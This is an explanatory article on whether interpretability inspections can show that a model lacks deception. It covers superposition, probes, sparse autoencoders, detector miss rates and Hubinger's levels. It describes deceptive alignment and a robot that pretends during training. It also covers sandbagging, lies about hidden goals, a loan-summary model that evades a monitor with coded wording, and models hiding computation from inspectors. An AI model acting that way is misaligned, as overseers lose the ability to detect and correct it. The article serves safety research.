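# Completeness guarantees in interpretability: judging whether an inspection of an AI system missed anything

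## How interpretability methods look inside a model

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what goes on inside a neural network. Most of its published results describe a pattern or mechanism that researchers found in a model. A smaller and harder line of work tries to show that something is absent, for instance that no part of a model computes how to mislead its users. This requires a completeness guarantee, which is a justified claim, under stated assumptions, that an inspection missed nothing of a specified kind. Whether anyone can give such a guarantee depends first on which parts of a model the available tools examine and which they leave out.

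### Weights, activations and layers

A neural network is a long calculation that uses adjustable numbers called weights, which stay fixed once training is over. A large language model has billions of them. The calculation runs in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear step, often a ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. It then passes the new list to the next layer. The intermediate numbers the network computes are called activations, and they change with every input.

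Most current language models are transformers, which first convert text into lists of numbers, one for each token (a word or a piece of one). *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes how each list passes through the model as a running total, called the residual stream, to which every layer adds something. Attention layers move information from one token's position to another's, and the MLP layers between them transform the information at each position. At the end, the model converts the total into a score for every possible next token. An inspector can therefore take readings in many places, but most methods take them in only a few.

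Anyone who has the model file can read all of these numbers, but reading the weights does not settle what the model will do. Developers design the training process rather than writing the weights themselves, and Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that in almost all cases developers do not understand the mechanisms that training produces. The weights carry no labels, and what each one contributes depends on the activations that reach it, and therefore on the input. Different sets of weights can also produce the same behaviour. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that one can apply a random linear transformation to the lists of numbers that stand for a model's input words, undo it in the weights that follow, and get a model that behaves identically. Running the model shows what it does only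 on the inputs one has tried.

Even a small network can use a method that people don't expect. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face). A person might do this with simple carries, but the network used a method based on Fourier transforms, which split signals into waves. Researchers understood this only in retrospect.

### Features and superposition

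Researchers therefore look for units larger than a single weight. The usual one is the feature, a pattern in the activations that stands for something, such as a place or an intention. Some features have a neuron (one number in a layer's list) to themselves, but Elhage and colleagues found that this is rare in large language models. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

The common working assumption is instead that a feature is a direction, meaning a fixed weighted combination of neurons. When several features are active at once, the activation is the sum of their directions, each scaled by the feature's strength: h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …, where fᵢ is the strength of feature i and wᵢ is its direction. This is called the linear representation hypothesis. Much evidence supports it for some concepts, but according to work that Sharkey and colleagues cite, at least some models represent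 some concepts in other ways.

A layer with two neurons has room for only two directions at right angles to each other. It can still hold more than two features if their directions overlap, and this storing of more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the case of three features in two dimensions, which is small enough to do by hand. Suppose the features are "in French", "mentions a dog" and "about music", and let their directions point 120 degrees apart:

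- French: (1, 0)
- dog: (−0.5, 0.87)
- music: (−0.5, −0.87)

Reading a feature back means multiplying the stored pair by that feature's direction, number by number, adding the two products, and applying a ReLU. Before the ReLU, a direction multiplied by itself gives 1, while a direction multiplied by either of the others gives −0.5, which is the interference.

| Strength of French, dog, music | Stored pair | Readings before the ReLU | Readings after the ReLU |
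|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | (0.75, 0.43) | 0.75, 0, −0.75 | 0.75, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When a text is in French and has no dog or music, all three features are read correctly because the ReLU removes the negative interference. When French and the dog are both present at full strength, each reads at half strength. If the dog is faint enough relative to the French, it reads as exactly zero, even though it has changed the stored pair of numbers. A decoder that could assume at least one of the three features was absent would recover all three strengths from that pair. But when all three features are at full strength, their directions cancel, and the stored pair is the same as for a text with none of them. As Shi and colleagues note, no decoder can tell those two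 texts apart.

Networks learn to store more features than they have dimensions when the features are rare. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Interference between features causes most of its errors when several appear together, which seldom happens with rare features, so storing the extra ones adds little error. The experiment used made-up data and very small networks, and Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much carries over to real ones.

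Superposition is another reason not to trust the weights on their own. A connection calculated between two features includes a contribution from every other feature whose direction overlaps theirs. Shi and colleagues describe a one-layer language model in which, for one feature, the real connections and the interference fell in the same range of sizes, so no cut-off would separate them.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis

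A probe is a small classifier trained to detect one property from activations recorded at a chosen place in a model. It is trained on inputs labelled as having or lacking the property, and then scores new inputs. This tests whether a classifier that simple can read the property at that place. It does not cover other layers or properties that nobody thought to label. Because a probe detects only correlations, it also can't show whether the model uses the information. Shi and colleagues describe a study of chess models in which probes scored 0.89 for castling rights on a network with random, untrained weights, because castling rights correlate with the move number and the form of the transcript. Low scores can also mislead. If two rare features share a single dimension by pointing in opposite directions, a linear probe, which only weighs and adds activations, accounts for at most half the variation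 in each, however rare they are, while a probe with a ReLU recovers nearly all of it.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels on a very large number of activations from one place in the model, that rewrites each activation h as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. Its first half computes how strongly each feature is present, z = ReLU(Uh + b), and its second half adds the corresponding directions back together, ĥ = Dz + c. Training adjusts U, D, b and c to shrink the gap between h and ĥ while keeping most entries of z at zero. The result is a list of directions and, for any input, the few in use. People or language models must then work out what each direction stands for, usually by looking at the texts that activate it most. The method answers the open-ended question of what a layer's activity breaks down into, but it misses whatever the sum fails to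 reproduce and any layer without its own autoencoder. It also doesn't examine the weights that do the computing, and Sharkey and colleagues stress that directions in the activations interact with a network's mechanisms but are not themselves the mechanisms. The features it finds also depend on the training text. Sharkey and colleagues report that autoencoders trained on general pretraining data mostly lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, whereas those trained on chat-formatted data had them.

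Circuit analysis looks for the part of a neural network responsible for a given task. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, describe the network as a graph of neurons joined by weights and call the responsible part of that graph a circuit. The researcher supplies a task, prompts on which the model performs it, and altered prompts that corrupt the relevant information. The result is a set of components and connections said to produce the behaviour, ideally with an account of what each one does. In the best-known case, the prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the model should continue with "Mary". Researchers traced this ability in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, to 26 attention heads (units within the attention layers). Some detect the repeated name, others keep the model from attending to it, and others copy the remaining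 name into the answer. Sawant and Krejčí describe an automated search that works backwards from the output. It replaces the activation on one connection at a time with its value from an altered prompt, and deletes the connection if the output shifts by less than a set threshold. Circuit analysis identifies which parts matter for one task on one set of prompts, but leaves the model's other abilities unexamined. Sharkey and colleagues add that researchers have so far picked tasks because they are simple to define and study.

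### What a detector catches and what it misses

Any of these methods can serve as a detector once someone sets a threshold above which it raises an alarm. The true positive rate is the share of real cases the detector flags, and the miss rate is the share it doesn't flag, so a detector with a true positive rate of 90% has a miss rate of 10%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Lowering the threshold generally raises both the true and false positive rates, so neither means much without the other.

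In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase or clearing out an inbox, and put them under various kinds of pressure. One of the nine, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, judged whether the reports to the user matched the log of what had happened. The researchers then ran the transcripts through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained a probe on its activations at layer 27 to detect falsification, an explicit claim that the log contradicts. They tested the probe on 37 runs with falsification and 295 without, all by Google's Gemini models. The probe did very well by one common measure: given a random run of each kind, it would score the falsifying run higher about 98% of the time. But with the threshold set so that 1% of neutral turns raised a false alarm, it caught only 7 of the 37 falsifying runs. It caught 21 at 2% and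 all 37 at 5%.

That last result is weaker than it sounds because false alarms are counted per turn and catches per run. Runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 5% per turn would flag more than half of all harmless runs of that length. They probably cluster, so the real share may well be lower, but it is unlikely to be as low as 5%. The probe also read GLM's activations as GLM processed transcripts produced by Gemini models. Its success therefore shows that the transcripts contain a readable signal, but the probe did not examine the internals of the model that was deceiving.

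Lies about a model's own aims seem harder to catch. *Telling FIBS* (2026) compares three detectors on models that deny having a hidden goal. At a false positive rate of 2%, each detector caught a median of roughly 40% of the lies. Calculating such a rate requires knowing which statements are lies, so it can't be done for a model whose aims nobody knows.

Detectors also tend to be narrow. Drawing on an analysis of 2,000 probes, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) casts doubt on a universal deception detector. It recommends probes aimed at particular types of deception, though these have a lower true positive rate on the types they do not target. An inspector who finds a feature for deception, and shows that altering it changes what the model does, has established that the model contains at least one. Finding none does not establish that the model has none, because a feature may be in a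 layer nobody read, belong to a type of deception nobody labelled, or share its direction with something stronger, like the faint dog in the French text, whose reading was zero.

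## Stating what an inspection is meant to rule out

"We found no deception" is a claim about the model only if the inspector also states which parts of the model the search covered, which inputs it used, and what would have counted as deception. Without those details, it only describes a search. Two claims that sound alike can require very different amounts of searching.

### One part or the whole model

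The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (2022), in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, separated questions about a chosen piece of a model, such as "what does this attention head do?", from questions about all of it, such as "does X exist anywhere in the model?". His example is a neuron that detects cats. Write Cat(n) for "neuron n detects cats". A claim about one particular neuron, a, has no quantifier:

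Cat(a)

Studying neuron a is enough to settle it. A claim about the whole model does have a quantifier:

∃n Cat(n)

This means that at least one neuron detects cats. An absence claim denies such a statement, and there are two equivalent ways to write the denial:

¬∃n Cat(n), which is the same as ∀n ¬Cat(n)

Saying that no neuron detects cats is the same as saying that every neuron is something other than a cat detector. Writing the claim with ∀ makes it clear that proving it requires a verdict on every neuron in the model.

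Hubinger used "best-case transparency" to mean understanding chosen parts of a model, with no assurance about the rest. He used "worst-case transparency" to mean being able to answer questions about the whole model, such as whether a given property occurs anywhere in it. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, found those names confusing and proposed "partial" and "comprehensive" interpretability. His terms fit better because the difference lies in how much of the model a claim covers, while "worst case" suggests unusually bad inputs.

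### Why absence is harder to show than presence

An inspector needs only one example to prove that a model contains something. Once they find a neuron that detects cats and check it properly, they can stop, however little of the model they have examined. To prove that the model contains no such neuron, they have to rule out every neuron.

That search ends because a network has a finite number of neurons, but most interesting mechanisms are combinations of parts. The circuit that supplies the missing name in GPT-2 small uses 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. There are 2¹⁴⁴ possible sets of heads, or about 2 × 10⁴³, even without counting MLP neurons. Nobody can examine these one at a time, so an absence claim about circuits needs an argument that rules out a great many combinations at once.

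An inspector can also look in the right place and miss something. Mahran (2026) proves in *What Lies Beyond Perception* that if a probe's readings of a model's activations differ between two inputs, the activations must differ too, so the model has registered a difference between the inputs. Equal readings don't rule out a difference in the activations unless the probe always gives different activations different readings. The feature for the faint dog in the French text, for example, read zero, just as it would have with no dog at all.

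The proof takes one line and assumes almost nothing about neural networks, so it is hard to dispute. But it only covers whether a model distinguishes two inputs at the place the probe reads. It doesn't cover how the model later uses that difference, which is what a claim about deception concerns.

Sparse autoencoders add a further gap, because the inspector studies a second network that stands in for part of the original. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that two networks can produce the same output by different internal computations. If researchers find no deception circuit in the stand-in, this shows only that they could not find one there, which Barez and colleagues consider far from a useful guarantee where safety is critical. They suggest testing whether matching interventions on the two networks have matching effects, and looking for a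 theorem that limits how far the two computations can differ when the stand-in reconstructs the activations to a given accuracy.

### Choosing the property and the units

"No feature in this model represents deception" may look like the claim a safety inspector wants. Elhage and colleagues explain why it isn't. A model that represents the world has to represent bad behaviour too, and one that can summarise a spy novel or recognise a phishing email presumably has some feature for deceit. They suggest that it may be possible to make a subtler claim, that no such feature takes part in certain circuits. With quantifiers this becomes:

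∀f ∀c: if Deceit(f) and Speaks(c), then f is not part of c

Here Deceit(f) means that feature f represents deceiving someone, and Speaks(c) means that circuit c determines what the model tells its user. This claim is closer to what matters, but checking it requires much more. The inspector now needs every feature of the relevant kind, every circuit that shapes the model's statements, and a reliable test of whether a given feature belongs to a given circuit.

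The claim also assumes that features are the right things to count. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature and were not firmly attached to any of them. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* objects to the plan of listing a model's features and checking whether each is safe, because it relies on a strong version of the idea that models are made of features. The essay argues that strong versions are probably untrue. If some of a model's computation does not break down into features, "no feature is dangerous" could be true of a dangerous model.

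Defining deception is no easier. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind adapt a scale of deception from the study of animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape. A dog may whine at the door to be let out because whining has worked before, without any idea of what its owner believes. A poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent thinks. The researchers want a detector for the poker player's kind of deception, which they call strategic.

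Real cases are hard to place on this scale. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that developers trained to summarise loan applications for another copy of the model, which approved or rejected them. The training data rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which signalled whom to reject without triggering the penalty. It may have planned this or picked up a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities. An inspector who certifies that a model contains no strategic deception has to know which of these the term covers.

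A usable absence claim might read: "With these weights and any prompt of up to 10,000 tokens, no circuit that determines what the model tells its user draws on a feature for causing false beliefs." Even this claim does not cover a model that uses longer prompts, keeps notes in an outside database, or misleads people through its actions.

### Deceptive alignment

Hubinger wants comprehensive interpretability mainly because of a property called deceptive alignment, which means that a model behaves well in training because it understands the training process and has other aims. This is narrower than being able to lie. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) gives three conditions for it:

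- The model has an objective that extends beyond the next change to its weights.
- It can represent the fact that training selects it for some objective, and has some idea of what that objective is.
- It expects the threat of modification to end eventually, because training finishes or because of something it does itself.

The paper illustrates the incentive with a robot on a three-by-three grid. Training rewards the robot for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. It runs five times, and training can change it only after the first two runs. If it goes to B on the first run, training changes its objective to A, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on both of the first two runs, training leaves its objective unchanged, and it can go to B on the remaining three. Pretending therefore gets it three visits to B instead of one. The example assumes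 that the robot already has the wrong objective and knows all the rules. It shows why such a system would pretend, but not how often training produces one.

Deceptive alignment is hard to rule out by testing. A deceptively aligned model can behave just like an aligned one on the training inputs, and Hubinger notes that it might misbehave only in situations that are very hard for people to simulate. Inspecting the model's internals can also mislead. *Risks from Learned Optimization* distinguishes a model that has adopted the training objective as its own from one that merely contains information about that objective. An inspector could find a clear representation of the objective in either model, so a claim that deceptive alignment is absent has to be about which objective the model pursues.

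### Hubinger's eight levels

An inspection can fail because the model resists it or because of the training process. An inspection tool is robust to training if its answers stay correct when developers train a model on them. Suppose a tool's output indicates that a model values gold coins, and the developers penalize that output during training. If the tool is robust, training produces a model that no longer values gold coins; otherwise, the model may still value them in some form the tool doesn't detect.

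Hubinger arranged the problems of interpretability into eight levels, roughly from easier to harder.

| Level | Coverage | What the tool examines | Must it survive being trained on? | May the model be trying to evade it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Partial | The finished model | No | No |
| 2 | Partial | The training process | No | No |
| 3 | Partial | The model, while it trains on the tool's output | Yes | No |
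| 4 | Comprehensive | The finished model | No | No |
| 5 | Comprehensive | The training process | No | No |
| 6 | Comprehensive | The model, while it trains on the tool's output | Yes | No |
| 7 | Comprehensive | The training process, and through it the finished model | No | Yes |
| 8 | Comprehensive | The model, while it trains on the tool's output | Yes | Yes |

A "No" in the last column means that the level offers no assurance about a model that does try to evade inspection.

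At **Level 1**, researchers would have a sound understanding of most of the main parts of most trained models. Hubinger saw scale as the only obstacle to this. This understanding would still not rule out deception, which could be in the unexplained parts or in the interactions between well-understood parts.

**Level 2** adds an account of how those parts form. Researchers had already made a start on this in 2022, when they found a sudden change during the training of language models that marks the appearance of induction heads. These are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern, so after "A B … A" they predict "B".

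**Level 3** requires the tool to keep working when its output is used to train the model, but only for claims about particular parts of the model. Hubinger described progress on this level as essentially nonexistent. He proposed a small experiment using a measure associated with attention heads that copy text. Researchers would train a small model until all of its heads counted as copying heads by that measure. They would then check whether the heads only copied text or also did other things that the measure missed.

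**Level 4** is the first level that supports claims of absence. For any ordinary trained model that is not trying to evade inspection, the tool would reliably determine, for example, whether the model has learned a given fact or contains a given kind of algorithm. Hubinger recommended working towards this level through auditing games, in which one team plants a flaw in a model and another tries to find it. Researchers have since built such games, including Anthropic's AuditBench, which consists of 56 language models with planted behaviours that they do not disclose when asked.

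**Level 5** would explain when and why a property appeared anywhere in the model during training, so developers could watch a bad objective develop.

**Level 6** is the first level at which Hubinger thinks a solution to alignment is within reach. Developers could train a model to have no part that works in some forbidden way, provided the model never becomes deceptive. They might even prevent deception by training away something it requires, such as planning far ahead.

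**Level 7** requires correct answers about a model that is actively trying to prevent them. Hubinger expects this to be harder than level 6 because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights in training, is a simple process that works in small steps, whereas a deceptive model could be as clever as the people inspecting it. Such a model could avoid thinking about deception very often, or resolve to behave well until something very strange happened, without needing to understand its own weights. Hubinger also gives two reasons why level 6 might be harder. Gradient descent acts on the model's internals more directly than the model can, and training usually has far more computing power behind it.

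**Level 8** would let developers take a deceptive model and train the deception out of it, with a tool whose answers stayed correct throughout.

Hubinger leaves out a separate level for inspecting a finished deceptive model because he suspects that the only workable way to understand such a model is to watch it being trained. His argument shows at most that watching the training would be enough, so some other method might also work.

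He also expects comprehensive interpretability to require progress on partial interpretability, and thinks one possible route is to explain more and more parts until none are left. Wentworth disagrees and expects that overcoming most of the difficulty in covering the whole model will require a different approach from the start.

A level 4 tool gives correct answers about models that are not trying to evade it. To rely on those answers, an inspector must already know that the model is not trying to evade the tool, which is a level 7 problem. Hubinger draws the same conclusion about level 5, but treats level 6 as a possible exception because developers might use a level 6 tool to remove something that deception needs.

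There is little sign yet of a tool that would break the circle. The UK's AI Security Institute ran an auditing game on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can, and found no dependable way to detect it. Further training on the same kind of task reliably removed the sandbagging, but it also improved honest models, so a higher score afterwards did not reveal which models had been holding back. The institute found sandbagging easier to remove than to detect, which is the reverse of Hubinger's order. This is only weak evidence against him, because the training relied on task performance, while his levels concern training on a tool that reads the model's internals.

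### How much a clean result should reassure

Even a good inspection misses some cases, and simple arithmetic shows how much that matters. The figures here are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real model. Suppose that an inspection reaches 90% of the relevant computation, that it recognises the property in 90% of the cases it reaches, and that its definition covers 80% of the dangerous variants. If these are independent, the share of real cases it detects is

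0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.648, or about 65%.

Now suppose that before the inspection there was a 10% chance that the model had the property. Picture 1,000 such models. About 100 have the property, and the inspection catches 65 of them and misses 35. The other 900 pass, assuming no false alarms. That makes 935 clean results, of which 35 are wrong, or about 3.8%. The same calculation as a formula, with prior probability q and detection rate d, is

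probability after a clean result = q(1 − d) / (q(1 − d) + 1 − q).

The inspection has cut the risk by somewhat more than half. That is useful but far from ruling the property out, even though each of the three figures looked reasonably good.

| Assumption | Real cases detected | Risk left after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| The figures above | 65% | 3.8% |
| All three figures at 97% | 91% | 1.0% |
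| All three figures at 99% | 97% | 0.3% |
| As above at 65%, but half of the models with the property evade completely | 32% | 7.0% |
| Every model with the property evades completely | 0% | 10% |

False alarms make little difference here. If 5% of harmless models failed the inspection, a clean result would leave a risk of 4.0%. The prior matters much more. With a prior of 50%, a clean result from the original inspection leaves a 26% risk, and with a prior of 1% it leaves about 0.35%. People who disagree about how likely deceptive alignment is can therefore accept the same inspection and still differ greatly in how worried they are.

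The weakest assumption is that the misses are independent. If the variants that the definition omits tend to be in the parts that the inspection doesn't reach, detection rises to as much as 72%. If they are never there, it falls to 63%. Either way, the remaining risk changes little, staying between 3.0% and 3.9%. Evasion is a more serious problem, because if a model keeps the relevant computation where inspectors don't look, inspecting almost everything else won't find it.

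The 90% figure for recognition may also be far too high. The detectors in *Telling FIBS* caught about 40% of lies about a hidden goal. Replacing 90% with 40% lowers overall detection to 29% and leaves a risk of 7.3%. The comparison is rough because those detectors judged single statements, and an inspector could collect many.

Smith and colleagues argue that researchers cannot yet measure the recognition rate for strategic deception. Measuring it requires examples that everyone can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and the existing ones are doubtful. Many come from telling a model to play a deceptive character, and a model that follows that instruction may not intend to deceive anyone. In others, the prompt may have changed what the model believes, so a statement that looks like a lie may be sincere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes more broadly that computer scientists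 cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that AI systems will avoid specific harmful behaviours.

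## Measuring how much of a model its known features cover

An inspector who claims to have covered 90% of a model needs a way to measure coverage. Researchers have worked on this mostly with sparse autoencoders, because they can compare an autoencoder's reconstruction with the model's real activations and measure what is missing. The result depends heavily on the measure they choose, and even a small gap can contain a feature that matters to the inspection.

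### The training objective

Training a sparse autoencoder makes the following quantity as small as possible, averaged over a very large number of activations:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ‖dᵢ‖

Here ‖h − ĥ‖² is the squared distance between the activation h and its reconstruction ĥ. The sum is a sparsity penalty, which adds up the strengths zᵢ of all the active features, each multiplied by the length ‖dᵢ‖ of that feature's direction dᵢ. Without the length, training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by making every zᵢ small and every dᵢ long. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used this objective on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model.

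The sparsity penalty can make a reconstruction omit a feature even when the autoencoder has a direction for it. Suppose a feature has strength s, and its direction has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others. Recording it at strength z gives a loss of (s − z)² + λz, where λz is the penalty. This loss is lowest at z = s − λ/2. With λ = 1, the best z for a feature of strength 3 is 2.5. For a feature of strength 0.4, the formula gives −0.1, but strengths can't be negative, so the best z is zero. In this simple case, any feature weaker than λ/2 drops out of the reconstruction.

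Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI avoided the shrinkage in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k strongest features for each token. They set the rest to zero, so a faint feature is still lost if it falls outside the top k.

### Three measures of coverage

**Variance explained** compares the reconstruction error with the error from always guessing the average activation h̄:

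variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. Each explained at least 65% of the variance, with an average of fewer than 300 features active per token. Explained variance counts all variation equally, whether or not the model uses it.

**Loss recovered** tests whether the rest of the model can work with the reconstruction. Researchers run the model, replace the real activations at one layer with ĥ, and let the later layers continue. They then measure the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Its unit is the nat. They compare the result with the loss when they set the activations to zero:

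loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with ĥ) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

OpenAI's largest autoencoder, which has 16 million features and was trained on GPT-4, scored 98.2% on this measure. Gao and colleagues reported the figure in a footnote and warned against the measure, because setting the residual stream to zero does so much damage that even a very poor reconstruction scores well by comparison.

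"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" prefers to measure **equivalent training compute**, the compute needed to train an ordinary model to the same loss. When a 16-million-feature reconstruction replaced GPT-4's original activations, the model's loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

The 98.2% and 10% figures describe the same autoencoder, and both can be true. For example, if the normal loss were 2 nats and the loss with zeros were 12, recovering 98.2% of the difference would leave a gap of 0.18 nats. That is small next to 10, but language models improve slowly as compute grows, so it can represent a large difference in training compute. The compute measure is more informative, but it doesn't show which abilities the reconstruction damaged. All three measures also cover only a single layer.

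An autoencoder can get a perfect reconstruction score without revealing any structure in the model's activations. Gao and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with unlimited features could assign a separate one to every possible activation, and so reconstruct each activation with a single active feature.

### Why rare features barely change an average

All three measures are averages over ordinary text, which makes them poor at detecting the loss of a rare feature. Suppose a feature matters on one token in a million, and that omitting it costs 10 nats there. That is a severe failure, because the model's probability for the correct token falls by a factor of about 22,000, for instance from 90% to 0.004%. The effect on the mean loss is

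1/1,000,000 × 10 nats = 0.00001 nats.

If an autoencoder lacked a thousand such features, each mattering on different tokens, the mean loss would rise by only 0.01 nats, and loss recovered on the made-up scale above would still be 99.9%. A researcher testing on a random million tokens would have a 37% chance of never seeing any given one of these features in use. Yet a deployed model that processes a billion tokens a day would use each of them about a thousand times daily.

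Averaging also affects which features the autoencoder learns. It can learn only a limited number, and training favors those that reduce the average error most. A feature that is rare in the training text has little effect on that average, however much it matters when it appears. The autoencoder would therefore be less likely to learn a feature for deception that the model attempts only in unusual circumstances.

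### Looking for things the model knows

Researchers can measure coverage by listing things the model demonstrably knows and checking whether each has a feature. Templeton and colleagues did this with the boroughs of London. When asked, Claude 3 Sonnet could name all of the boroughs, and tens of streets in many of them. The researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs in their largest autoencoder, which had 34 million features.

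For tests of this kind, they gave the model a prompt naming the concept and took the five features most active on the last token. Claude wrote an explanation of what each feature responds to, and a person judged whether any of the explanations specifically identified the concept. A borough could therefore fail because its feature ranked below the top five, or because Claude explained the feature badly. This makes the 60% a rough figure, but unlike variance explained, it is measured against a known list of what there was to find.

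The researchers then checked which chemical elements, cities, animals and foods had their own features, testing 100 to 200 concepts in each category. Whether a concept had its own feature depended closely on how often its name appeared in text similar to the autoencoder's training data. Many features in the larger autoencoders were dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens.

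| Features in the list | Dead | Remaining | Features for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1 million | 1 |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | 11 |

In each autoencoder, a concept was more likely than not to have its own feature if its frequency was above a threshold slightly below one divided by the number of live features. With 12 million live features, the threshold is a little rarer than once in 12 million tokens. To reach the same likelihood for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, an autoencoder would need roughly a billion live features, about 80 times as many. Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether this depended on a concept's frequency in the autoencoder's training data or in the model's, because the two datasets were very similar.

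The rule is based on single words with few other meanings, and nobody knows how well it applies to something like an intention to mislead, which has no fixed word to count. If it holds roughly, finding a property that is ten times rarer takes an autoencoder about ten times larger, and an inspector can't tell in advance how rare the property is.

An autoencoder can capture information about a concept without having a dedicated feature for it. Templeton and colleagues note that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. The reconstruction could then be accurate even though a search for a New York City feature found nothing. An inspector looking for a deception feature could likewise miss deception if the autoencoder represented it through a combination of more general features.

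Gao and colleagues also checked for expected features, using 61 yes-or-no classification tasks on properties such as the sentiment of a text. For each task, they trained a separate one-input probe on every feature and kept the best result. They found that the measure took little compute but was noisy, and they thought its main limitation was that it makes strong assumptions about which features are natural. Like the borough test, it can reveal a missing feature only if someone thought to test for it.

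*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes specialised sparse autoencoders for rare concepts. This is a sensible response to the frequency problem, but it helps only once the inspector has chosen a subject to examine.

Even a feature that has been found may be mislabeled, because its label usually comes from the texts that activate it most strongly. The forum post *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the text that activates the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature has nothing to do with the bridge. A label can also be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that activates only at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", but an automated scoring method gives a high score to the explanation "stop". An inspector who reads through a list of harmless-sounding labels therefore hasn't confirmed what the features respond to.

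### What the autoencoder leaves unexplained

If the missing part of a reconstruction consisted only of features that the autoencoder had not yet learned, a larger autoencoder would eventually find them. The OpenAI results gave an early reason for doubt. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the unexplained share of variance in their GPT-4 autoencoders, where n is the number of features in the list and k is the number active on each token:

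exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

Only the first part shrinks as the list grows, because the second doesn't depend on n. For 16 million features with 32 active at a time, the two parts come to about 10% and 20%, leaving 30% unexplained. Doubling the list would reduce that total by only about one percentage point, and a list of any size would leave at least 20% unexplained. The formula can't hold indefinitely, because an autoencoder with unlimited features could reconstruct everything. But over the sizes that are practical to train, it suggests that the method can't capture something in the activations. Gao and colleagues also found that larger language models needed larger autoencoders to reach the same accuracy.

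In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) examined the unexplained part using about 247,000 activations and publicly available autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1. For each autoencoder, they found the fixed linear transformation that best predicted the error, h − ĥ, from the original activation h. If the error is a sum of directions the autoencoder has not learned, a linear transformation should be able to pick out many of them. They called the predicted part linear error and the rest nonlinear error.

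The transformation explained between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the autoencoder. The linear error shrank as the autoencoders grew. In the middle layers that were studied most closely, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as long as the number of active features stayed the same, but it fell slightly in some other layers.

Engels and colleagues then trained new autoencoders on each kind of error. The one trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for linear error, and its features were somewhat harder to interpret. A better method of choosing feature strengths left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. The differences are modest, but all three results suggest that nonlinear error contains fewer ordinary features that a larger list would capture.

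The model uses information in the nonlinear error, so an inspector cannot dismiss that error as noise, although nobody yet knows what the information is. Engels and colleagues added each kind of error back to the reconstruction and ran the rest of the model. Both kinds reduced the loss roughly in proportion to their size.

They also found that larger autoencoders mostly did badly on the same tokens as smaller ones. This helps an inspector, because the size of the error on each token is easy to calculate and shows where the list of features is least adequate. It helps less with faint or rare features, because missing one may add very little to the error.

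### Whether the features are the model's own units

Coverage can only be expressed as a percentage of a model's features if the model has a definite number of them. The San Francisco example casts doubt on that, since one feature became two and then eleven as the autoencoder grew. Any of the three counts could be useful, but the method doesn't show which, if any, matches the number in the model.

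Leask and colleagues studied this more systematically in 2025 by training autoencoders of different sizes on the same model and inserting features from a larger one into a smaller one, as Lin and Liu (2026) describe in *Position*. About a third of the larger autoencoder's features were absent from the smaller one, so the larger one did more than divide the same material more finely. Leask and colleagues also found that features from the larger autoencoder could be broken down into combinations of simpler ones. For example, a feature for Einstein might break down into features for scientists, Germany and fame.

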